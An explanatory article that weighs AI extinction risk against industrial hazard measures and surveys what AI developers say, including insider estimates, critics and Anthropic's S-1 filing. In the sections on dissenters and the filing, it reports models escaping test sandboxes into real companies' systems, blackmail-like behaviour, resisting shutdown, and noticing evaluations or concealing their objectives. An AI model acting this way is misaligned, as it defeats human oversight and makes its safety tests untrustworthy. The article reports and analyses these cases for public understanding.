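# Is the risk of human extinction from AI comparable to industrial hazards, and how do AI developers describe it?

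## What is being compared, and the terms needed

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, wrote of the race to develop more capable AI that "no other human activity poses this level of danger." *The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All*, Gizmodo's news story about the resignation, objected that dangerous human activities would have to include the continued emission of greenhouse gases and a current war in which one side holds the world's largest nuclear arsenal.

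Coxon meant human extinction. The same post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted at length, warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, experts who share this worry generally see two ways it could happen: people could turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Some of the loudest warnings come from inside the AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

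Other industries can also kill large numbers of people, and their regulators have spent decades working out how to measure the danger of a reactor or a chemical plant. Whether AI belongs on the same scale, and where, depends a good deal on what "level of danger" means. Neither Coxon's sentence nor Gizmodo's reply included a number. A nuclear war could kill billions of people and still leave survivors, so AI might be capable of killing more people than a nuclear war but less likely to kill anyone, in which case Coxon and Gizmodo could both be right.

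### Extinction, doom and loss of control

Extinction risk is the probability that an event kills every human being. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that covers extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of human control over the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea, and his definition includes any drastic and permanent destruction of the potential for desirable future development. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research group at Oxford, called "existential risk" jargon and recommended the narrower "extinction risk" for public use because it thought everyone would understand it.

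Estimates of the two risks can differ widely. Someone might, without contradiction, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20% and the chance of extinction at 2% if they expect people to survive in most of the bad futures.

Much of the public argument uses a looser expression, p(doom), for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios noted that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Speakers also often leave out the time span. One person's 10% may be the probability that everyone dies within ten years, while another's may be the probability that people lose control over their future at some point this century.

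Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, defines as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. One way to get from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research, and so on. If each round is faster than the last, people have less time to test a system before its successor arrives. Coxon combined the two ideas in accusing the companies of racing to "self-improving superintelligence", a phrase quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

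The usual explanation for why such a system would hurt people involves misalignment, meaning that the system uses its abilities in ways that conflict with what its developers and users intend. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue those intentions. It mainly addresses one route to harm, loss of control, a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems. It would not remove every danger, since a system that faithfully obeys a user who wants to build a biological weapon still endangers everyone else.

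*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda for safety research, includes two scenarios under that heading. In one, AI systems pursuing their own goals actively undermine the measures meant to control them. In the other, people passively hand over control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes to over-reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions of society. Neither scenario has to end in extinction. The probability of extinction by that route is the probability of losing control multiplied by the chance that everyone dies once control is lost, and people who agree on the first number can disagree widely on the second.

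### Hazard, risk and expected deaths

Safety regulators distinguish between a hazard, which is a source of possible harm, and a risk, which is that harm together with its probability. OPSS, the British government's product safety office, similarly defines risk as a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives the example of a flammable substance in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The substance can burn no matter how it is handled, but the risk of an explosion depends on how much of it a company stores and how. The company can lower that risk by storing the substance better, using less of it, choosing a safer one or doing without.

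HSE only expects companies to examine hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm. Whether they should consider a foreseeable but unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on its consequences, so a low probability alone is not enough to exclude it.

For the risk to a single person, engineers use individual risk, the yearly probability that a given person dies from a given hazard. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering course in the Netherlands, calculates it as

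individual risk = (yearly probability of an accident) × (probability that the person dies if the accident happens)

Its figures run from about 1 in 100 a year for mountain climbing, through 1 in 10,000 for young men in traffic, to 1 in 10 million for the failure of a building or other structure.

Expected deaths in a population are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If everyone in a group faces the same individual risk, expected deaths also equal that risk multiplied by the size of the group, as *Risk Metrics*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), sets out for a workplace. TU Delft shows why both individual risk and expected deaths are needed, using a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. Expected deaths are 0.01 a year with 1,000 such cars on the road and 100 a year with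 10 million. The higher toll may well cause public outrage, although each driver's risk is unchanged.

Extinction is an unusual case for these measures because it would kill everyone, so the second term in the formula is 1 for every person alive. The individual risk is then the yearly probability of the event. This risk is the same for everyone, whereas a family can reduce its risk from a chemical plant by moving away.

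### Three senses of "comparable"

Two hazards can be comparable in the size of the worst outcome, in the probability of that outcome, or in the quality of the evidence for that probability. A hazard can rank high on one of these and low on another.

The worst possible accident at a chemical plant can be very bad even when its probability is low. The 1984 accident at Bhopal, in India, killed an estimated 3,000 people and severely injured more than 200,000. Dutch policy sets a limit of one in a million per year on the risk of death for someone permanently present at a home or school near a hazardous installation. TU Delft calculates that living with that risk constantly would shorten an average life by about one day. Bhopal did not operate under the Dutch limit, so the limit cannot be used to estimate how likely that disaster was. But a Dutch plant that meets the limit can still contain enough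 toxic gas to kill a great many people.

Expected deaths combine the probability of an accident and its death toll into one number, which loses some information. Suppose one installation has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that kills one person, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 100. Both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year. Hardly anyone would regard them as the same kind of problem, and many regulators deliberately treat the large, rare accident more strictly.

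Estimates of industrial risk are based largely on records of past accidents and data about how often components such as valves and pumps fail. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can check an estimate of its probability against past cases.

Regulators have faced a milder form of this difficulty. HSE observed in 2001 that new hazards often arise from processes that scientists only partly understand, and that decisions about them must rest on limited data. It advised that control measures should reflect the uncertainty and err on the side of health and safety. Where there are too few data to work out a likelihood, OPSS calls for expert judgment, with reasons for the estimate and a statement of its uncertainty. Most quoted values of p(doom) are given without reasons or a statement of uncertainty.

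Researchers who study loss of control are fairly open about the limits of their evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", but notes that tests of specific abilities, such as resisting shutdown, are making it more concrete. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, but warned policymakers against treating that finding as an upper limit on the risk. It also argued that they cannot rely solely on probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of a rare accident from the chances of the failures that would cause it.

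That warning is useful because people often forget that thin evidence is a reason to trust any estimate less, whether high or low. It doesn't justify confidence in an estimate of 10% or of zero.

### From a ten-year probability to a yearly one

Industrial risk limits are usually set per year, while people tend to discuss AI risk over decades. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon with a personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade." Comparing that estimate with an industrial limit requires converting it to a yearly probability.

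Call the yearly probability p. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times, or (1 − p)^T. If P is the probability that the event happens at some point in those T years, then 1 − P = (1 − p)^T. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

For a 10% risk over ten years, P is 0.10 and T is 10. The tenth root of 0.90 is about 0.9895, and subtracting that from 1 leaves 0.0105, or about 1.05% a year.

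Dividing a 10% chance over ten years by ten gives 1% a year, which is close enough for most purposes. Rougier (2016), in *Converting probabilities between time-intervals*, gives the rule of thumb that simple multiplication or division works as long as neither probability is above 10%. Above that, the error grows quickly. Multiplying a 25% yearly chance by five gives 125%, which is impossible, and the correct five-year figure is 76%. *Recurrence Interval Probabilities*, a natural disaster table from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), provides a check on converting from yearly to longer periods. An event with a 1% chance each year has about a 10% chance of happening within ten years and a 63% chance within a hundred.

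The time span matters as much as the percentage. The following figures all assume a 10% chance of extinction and a world population of eight billion.

| Period over which the 10% applies | Probability per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.6% | 208 million |
| 10 years | 1.05% | 84 million |
| 50 years | 0.21% | 17 million |
| 100 years | 0.105% | 8.4 million |

The actual number of deaths from this cause would be zero in almost every year and the entire human population in one year. The expected figure of 84 million deaths a year only allows a comparison with hazards that kill steadily.

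An individual risk of 1.05% a year is about what TU Delft gives for mountain climbing, although climbers choose to take that risk. It is also roughly 10,000 times the Dutch limit for homes near a chemical plant. If Hubinger's lower bound were too high by a factor of 1,000, the result would still be about ten times that limit. The estimate could be wrong by more than that, and we can't rule that out by calculation, because the 10% in the formula was one person's judgment.

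The formula also assumes that the probability is the same every year. That is reasonable for floods on a river that changes little, but it fits AI badly because the warnings are mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. If the whole 10% risk fell in the last two years of the decade, the yearly probability would be zero for eight years and about 5.1% in each of the last two. The 1.05% figure is an average over the decade and a poor guide to the risk in any particular year.

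## What AI company leaders and researchers say about extinction

People who build AI were warning of extinction long before Hubinger gave a number for the risk. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, wrote in a blog post that year, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that the development of superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He gave no number for the risk from AI, and he found it hard to say whether superhuman machines were ten years away or a hundred.

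### The 2023 statement and the first numbers

The best-known collective warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released on May 30, 2023. Its signatories said the world should give priority to reducing the chance that AI causes human extinction, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war."

The heads of three leading AI developers signed the statement: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed in all, according to the New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Some signatories, including the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament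 chief, had worked on the dangers named in the comparison or on related ones. The center said in its press release that it had checked each name by email or personal contact. It noted in its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that no Meta executives had signed.

The sentence compares priorities without giving probabilities. Someone could sign it while believing that extinction from AI is a hundred times less likely than another pandemic, because extinction would be so much worse. In TechTarget's *A look at 'risk of extinction from AI' statement*, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said researchers would have to map the risks before anyone could know whether AI was equivalent to nuclear war. The industry analyst Kashyap Kompella found "an element of hyperbole" in the statement because its aim was to persuade the public.

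Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. It also quotes him from April 2024, when he put the risk "of the existential threat" at more than 50%. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant a wider outcome or a longer period when he gave the higher figure.

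In 2025 Amodei said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That phrase could describe extinction, but it could also describe a permanent dictatorship or a war that most people survived. In a January 2026 essay he warned of what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarized as civilization-level damage, which also includes outcomes short of extinction.

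### September 2026

Coxon posted his resignation on X on Tuesday, September 8. He was 27 and had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He did this work first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic.

In seven posts, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, for different reasons. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He wrote that Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces a post in which he predicted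 systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources." He also thought that preventing the worst might take a temporary ban on improving model capabilities.

Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believe, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would later start cutting corners.

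Anthropic employees must stay six months before their shares vest, and Coxon left two months short of that. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He kept his OpenAI shares, but they would presumably lose value under the ban he had suggested. Fortune (2026) took the lost Anthropic shares as a sign that he meant what he wrote. They do seem to be good evidence of that, though people can give up a great deal of money for a mistaken belief.

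The first post had 169 million views by September 13, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views. Paddo attributes the difference to the fact that this time people still working at the companies agreed in public.

In the reply that gave the 10% estimate, Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

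Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," he added. He wrote that the companies continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise get ahead. He also wrote that existing methods can nudge AI systems towards better behavior, but none can robustly align them.

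Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked which outcomes are supposed to be similarly bad. Marks did not list any in his parenthesis. He may therefore be describing a widespread belief in existential catastrophe, with an unknown share of his colleagues expecting extinction in particular.

Paul Christiano made his statement a day later, and it is the most carefully worded of the group. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and later worked on AI safety for the US Commerce Department. On September 9 he joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

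In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was now a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." He expected AI to take over AI research entirely within several months to several years. The six months after that could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade, and he believed the result would be superintelligence. Developers currently train AI agents to maximize reward, which might lead the agents to undermine human control and hide that they are doing so. If people lose control of a superintelligence, he wrote, "most people could die." He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

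Christiano put the risk of a loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which implies that he expects the annual risk to grow. If the first year passes safely, the chance of getting through the next two is 0.85 / 0.96, or about 0.885, which is a risk of about 5.9% a year if spread evenly. These are not estimates of extinction risk, since a loss of control might not kill everyone. If half of such losses did, the three-year risk of extinction would be 7.5%, but Christiano did not say what share he expected.

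Amodei told CNN on September 13, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," though they disagree about what to do. The day before, Amodei had published an essay in favor of pacing AI development, by which he did not mean halting model training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution" a few days before Coxon resigned, and supported both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI developers had signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

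### The November proposal

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

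Such limits would apply to the hazard itself and not to its probability of killing people, which nobody knows how to calculate for AI.

Capping a model's ability requires a way to measure it. Pachocki suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

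### The estimates side by side

Other company heads have said less or been less precise. Axios reported that Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, has put his p(doom) at around 20%. Hassabis and Suleyman signed the 2023 statement, which did not commit them to a probability. No executives from Mark Zuckerberg's company, Meta, signed that statement, although senior Meta researchers signed the July 2026 letter. A remark attributed to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calling Coxon's thread "outlandish" has circulated online, but paddo could not find a primary source for it.

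The table gives the outcome and period as each speaker stated them, or as news outlets reported them.

| Speaker and role | Year | Estimate | Outcome meant | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, former Google researcher | 2025 or earlier | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | more than 50% | "the existential threat" (not defined) | not given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | extinction | not given |
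| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" (not defined) | not given |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | not given | around 20% | p(doom) (not defined) | not given |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | not given | 99.99% | p(doom) (not defined) | not given |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic | 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
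| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | 2026 | 4% | irreversible loss of control | 1 year |
| Paul Christiano | 2026 | 15% | irreversible loss of control | 3 years |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | not given | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom) (not defined) | not given |

Only two of these estimates specify both extinction and a time period. Hinton's 10% over 20 years is about 0.53% a year, roughly half the yearly figure for Hubinger's lower bound. Amodei's 25% and Musk's 20% may refer to quite different things, although the numbers are close.

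Some estimates also depend on a condition that the speaker leaves out. Bensinger and colleagues do state theirs. They expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Someone who agrees could still put the overall risk at 5% if they think that governments will probably prevent this or that the methods will improve first.

### Researchers who reject the warning

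LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs. He told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

LeCun was discussing incidents that alarmed many other researchers in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into real companies' computers. He said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and called such incidents "totally preventable", blaming the developers for building leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain the models. Marks cited the same kind of incident as evidence of severe misbehavior, since no one had asked the models to break out. They disagree partly about what counts as an instruction. If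 a model is told to solve a hacking exercise and attacks a real company to get the answer, it is pursuing its assigned goal in a way nobody wanted. LeCun sees this as a containment problem that better engineers could fix. Marks thinks it shows that developers cannot reliably make models behave as intended, a problem that would get more dangerous as models improve.

Hinton and Bengio know the underlying technology as well as LeCun does, and both are deeply concerned, so expertise in neural networks evidently doesn't settle the question.

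Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, regards cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks. But he said he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (2026). Hamiel, who works in computer security, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026) and attributed the belief to the atmosphere inside the companies. That could explain why employees agree with one another, but it would not make the belief false. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, rejected the extinction warning as a "doom loop" and argued that the free market, industry collaboration and engagement with government could reduce the harms.

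Dissenters have interests too. LeCun runs a competing AI company, and the Pentagon was in a court dispute with Anthropic when Michael spoke. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say the warnings are marketing, but that charge is harder to apply to Coxon than to his former employers because he lost equity.

### What insiders know

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, distinguished between what Coxon could and could not know. After three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, Coxon could report what people there think, but not whether they are right. The evidence about what they think is now strong, since Hubinger, Marks and Benton confirmed his account under their own names while still employed at Anthropic.

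Employees of AI companies see some developments before the public does. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on August 28, 2026, and told reporters about it on September 8. Its staff could follow the model's progress long before anyone outside could test it. Coxon said that models recognizing when someone is testing them is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs." If employees see abilities growing faster than outsiders realize, their warnings that powerful systems will arrive soon deserve extra weight.

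That advantage is smaller for the later steps of the argument. An estimate of extinction risk also depends on whether a superintelligent system would turn against people, whether governments would act in time, and whether any weapon or disaster could kill everyone. No one at an AI developer has observed any of this. The last question is arguably one for epidemiologists and specialists in weapons or food supply, and working on pretraining gives no special insight into it.

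Insiders have also been wrong about things closer to their own work. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. This single recollection is weak evidence about insiders in general. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims more broadly that specialists consistently overestimate risks from their own field, and that forecasts become much less accurate beyond about five years. Christiano's estimates fall within that range, but Hubinger's ten-year estimate does not.

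### Who takes these jobs

People who fear AI are more likely than others to take jobs in AI safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and presented their new company as the more safety-minded one (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Marks wrote that he works at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction-level outcomes less likely. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith describes moving to the company from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

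This selection effect can be large. Suppose one in ten AI researchers considers extinction a serious possibility, and those who do are nine times as likely as the others to apply for safety jobs. Half of the applicants will then hold this belief, although none of them has learned anything new about AI. The belief would be five times as common in a poll of the safety team as in a poll of the whole field.

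LeCun makes this point more sharply, saying that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He attributes this agenda to effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members have long worried about AI. Amodei has denied being an adherent, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views.

Selection also works in the other direction, because people who think that building advanced AI is reckless may refuse to work for a developer, or resign as Coxon did. This removes some of the most worried people from the staff. Those who stay have a financial reason to believe that the danger is manageable. I would not guess the size of the net effect, which probably differs between a safety team and a sales department.

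Marks's remark about seniority is open to the same doubt. Senior employees may be more worried because they see more, or because they joined earlier, when the companies were small and mainly attracted people who already expected AI to become extremely powerful.

Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton had all worked for the same employer, where they could hear one another's arguments, so their agreement does not amount to four independent judgments. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applies Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of people repeating the warning is a poor guide to its accuracy.

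### Why a stated 10% is a judgment

Hubinger's 10% is his judgment of how likely extinction is, whereas a traffic death rate comes from counting deaths. People can check such judgments if a forecaster makes enough of them. When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 500 days, it should rain on about 50 of them. Hubinger's estimate can't be checked this way because it concerns a single event, and nobody would be left to check it if that event happened.

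Waiting will not help much either. If Christiano's 4% is correct, there is a 96% chance that the year to September 2027 passes without a loss of control. If the true risk is a hundred times smaller, the chance is 99.96%. An uneventful year is nearly as likely in both cases, so it would give people little reason to change their minds.

Some of the people who give these numbers acknowledge that they are very uncertain. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", based on gut feeling. LeCun agrees that any estimate is a wild guess. Christiano wrote that his figures express his subjective beliefs and roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he does not claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates. Axios wrote that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

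Hubinger's 10% is a guess, but he could have written 0.01%, so it shows that he regards extinction as a real possibility rather than a remote one. It is not evidence that 10% is a better estimate than 1% or 30%. LeCun's "zero concerns" is no more based on measurement than Hubinger's figure.

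## What AI companies write in stock filings and safety policies

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks posted their warnings as individuals and faced no legal penalty for a bad estimate, whereas a company that sells shares to the public must describe its risks or face lawsuits. Anthropic described its risks in its Form S-1, published on October 26, 2026. Companies file this registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before they first sell stock to the public.

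### Why companies list so many risks

A risk factor is a warning in that document about something that could make the shares lose value. SEC rules require companies to discuss the "material" ones. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A company therefore can't leave out a disaster merely because it is unlikely. HSE tells factory owners something similar about earthquakes.

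Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement omits a material fact it should have contained. They can sue the company, everyone who signed the statement, every director and the underwriting banks. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, but directors and banks can defend themselves by proving they investigated with reasonable care. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and twenty other banks worked on Anthropic's offering, which gave many lawyers reason to read the draft.

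Investors can't sue a company for warning of something that never happened, so lawyers add warnings and seldom remove them. In 2020 the SEC tried to discourage long risk sections by requiring a summary for any that run past 15 pages. Anthropic's is about six times that long.

Companies have no special legal reason to mention extinction. Section 11 compensates buyers for a fall in the value of their shares, up to the offering price, and no one would be left to sue after an extinction. But the warning may still protect Anthropic if a smaller AI disaster lowers its share price, since buyers would struggle to argue that the company had hidden the danger.

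### What Anthropic wrote

Anthropic wrote in its SEC filing that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. The warning is one long sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full. In it, Anthropic singled out systems that people misuse, copy, turn into weapons or allow to operate with a high degree of autonomy. Weeks before the filing, business reporters in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had wondered how the lawyers would handle the end of civilization as a risk factor, and tried drafting one.

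The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, goes slightly further than that sentence, which does not contain the word "extinction". An existential risk can leave survivors, and a catastrophic one can be much smaller. The sentence also gives no probability or time span. Nolan notes that Amodei has put his p(doom) at between 10% and 25%, but the sentence only reports that some people are concerned, so it would be equally true if he had said one in a million.

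Lawyers have good reason to prefer that form, because reporting other people's concerns carries less legal risk than stating the company's own opinion. Under *Omnicare* (2015), another Supreme Court decision, buyers can sue over an opinion in a registration statement if the company did not hold it or left out facts that undercut it. Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Companies therefore have an incentive to mention every danger, to avoid omitting one, while saying as little as possible about how likely they think each one is, to avoid later lawsuits.

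In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic mostly treats alignment as an ordinary problem. He thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, instead called these the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings. Both judgments seem right by different standards. Ordinary companies don't write such things about their products, but Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" within a decade is far stronger than the filing's report of concerns.

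Anthropic warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and said the cause could be misalignment, errors in specifying the system's objective, or self-preserving behavior.

Anthropic also said that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A model that misbehaved while doing this work, the company wrote, could undermine the research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. It added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

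An earlier draft contained a related admission, which The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Models may notice that they are being evaluated, which Anthropic called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A chemical company that wrote this about its pressure gauges would have trouble defending any accident probability calculated from their readings. The admission is a reason to put less trust in reassuring test results, though it doesn't mean that a disaster is likely.

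### Past events and possible ones

In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to proceed with a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, partly because Alphabet had presented a data security risk as hypothetical after discovering an actual flaw. Since then, companies have had a strong incentive to admit in their risk factors when something has already gone wrong.

Anthropic acknowledged that AI models, including its own, had shown behavior resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. According to Mills, four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, although the company found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic also acknowledged that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop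 chemical or biological weapons. People have already circumvented the safeguards against such misuse, and Anthropic expects that this may happen again.

These statements are better evidence than the sentence about existential risk because they describe events, someone at the company presumably had to check them, and buyers of the stock can sue if they are false. None of the events came anywhere near killing everyone, so it would still take a long argument to show from them that AI could cause extinction.

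Anthropic also told investors in the filing that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is part of staying at the frontier, and that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safeguards. Mowshowitz interprets the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, and reads Anthropic as saying that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. The company thus presents the same process as both a danger and a commercial necessity. The Straits Times reported that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work.

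### Measuring the filing by its length

Journalists emphasized the length of the risk section. Ortutay (2026) counted pages for the Associated Press in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, and Mills published word counts for Axios. SpaceX is a natural comparison because it acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026.

| Company | Length of risk factors | Share of the filing | Count from |
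|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 93 of 335 pages | 28% | Ortutay |
| SpaceX | 38 of more than 250 pages | 15% or less | Ortutay |
| Anthropic | 69,800 of 240,000 words | 29% | Chakravorti, citing Axios |
| Quantinuum | 50,400 words | not given | Mills |
| Meta | 15,600 words | not given | Mills |

Anthropic's risk section is about four and a half times as long as the one in Meta's 2012 filing, made when the company was called Facebook. But risk sections in general have grown. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used almost three-quarters as many words as Anthropic, though nobody seriously thinks quantum computers will cause human extinction. Length mostly reflects how many things could hurt the share price, including the loss of a big customer or a shortage of chips.

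Chakravorti, a business school dean, makes the more basic complaint that Anthropic covered the risks of AI to its shareholders but not the risks of its products to everyone else. He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam, and found that it mentioned over-reliance on AI once in passing and did not mention the loss of human skills. He wants a separate "Public Risk Statement", which would fit Anthropic's legal status as a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' interests against those of other people it affects.

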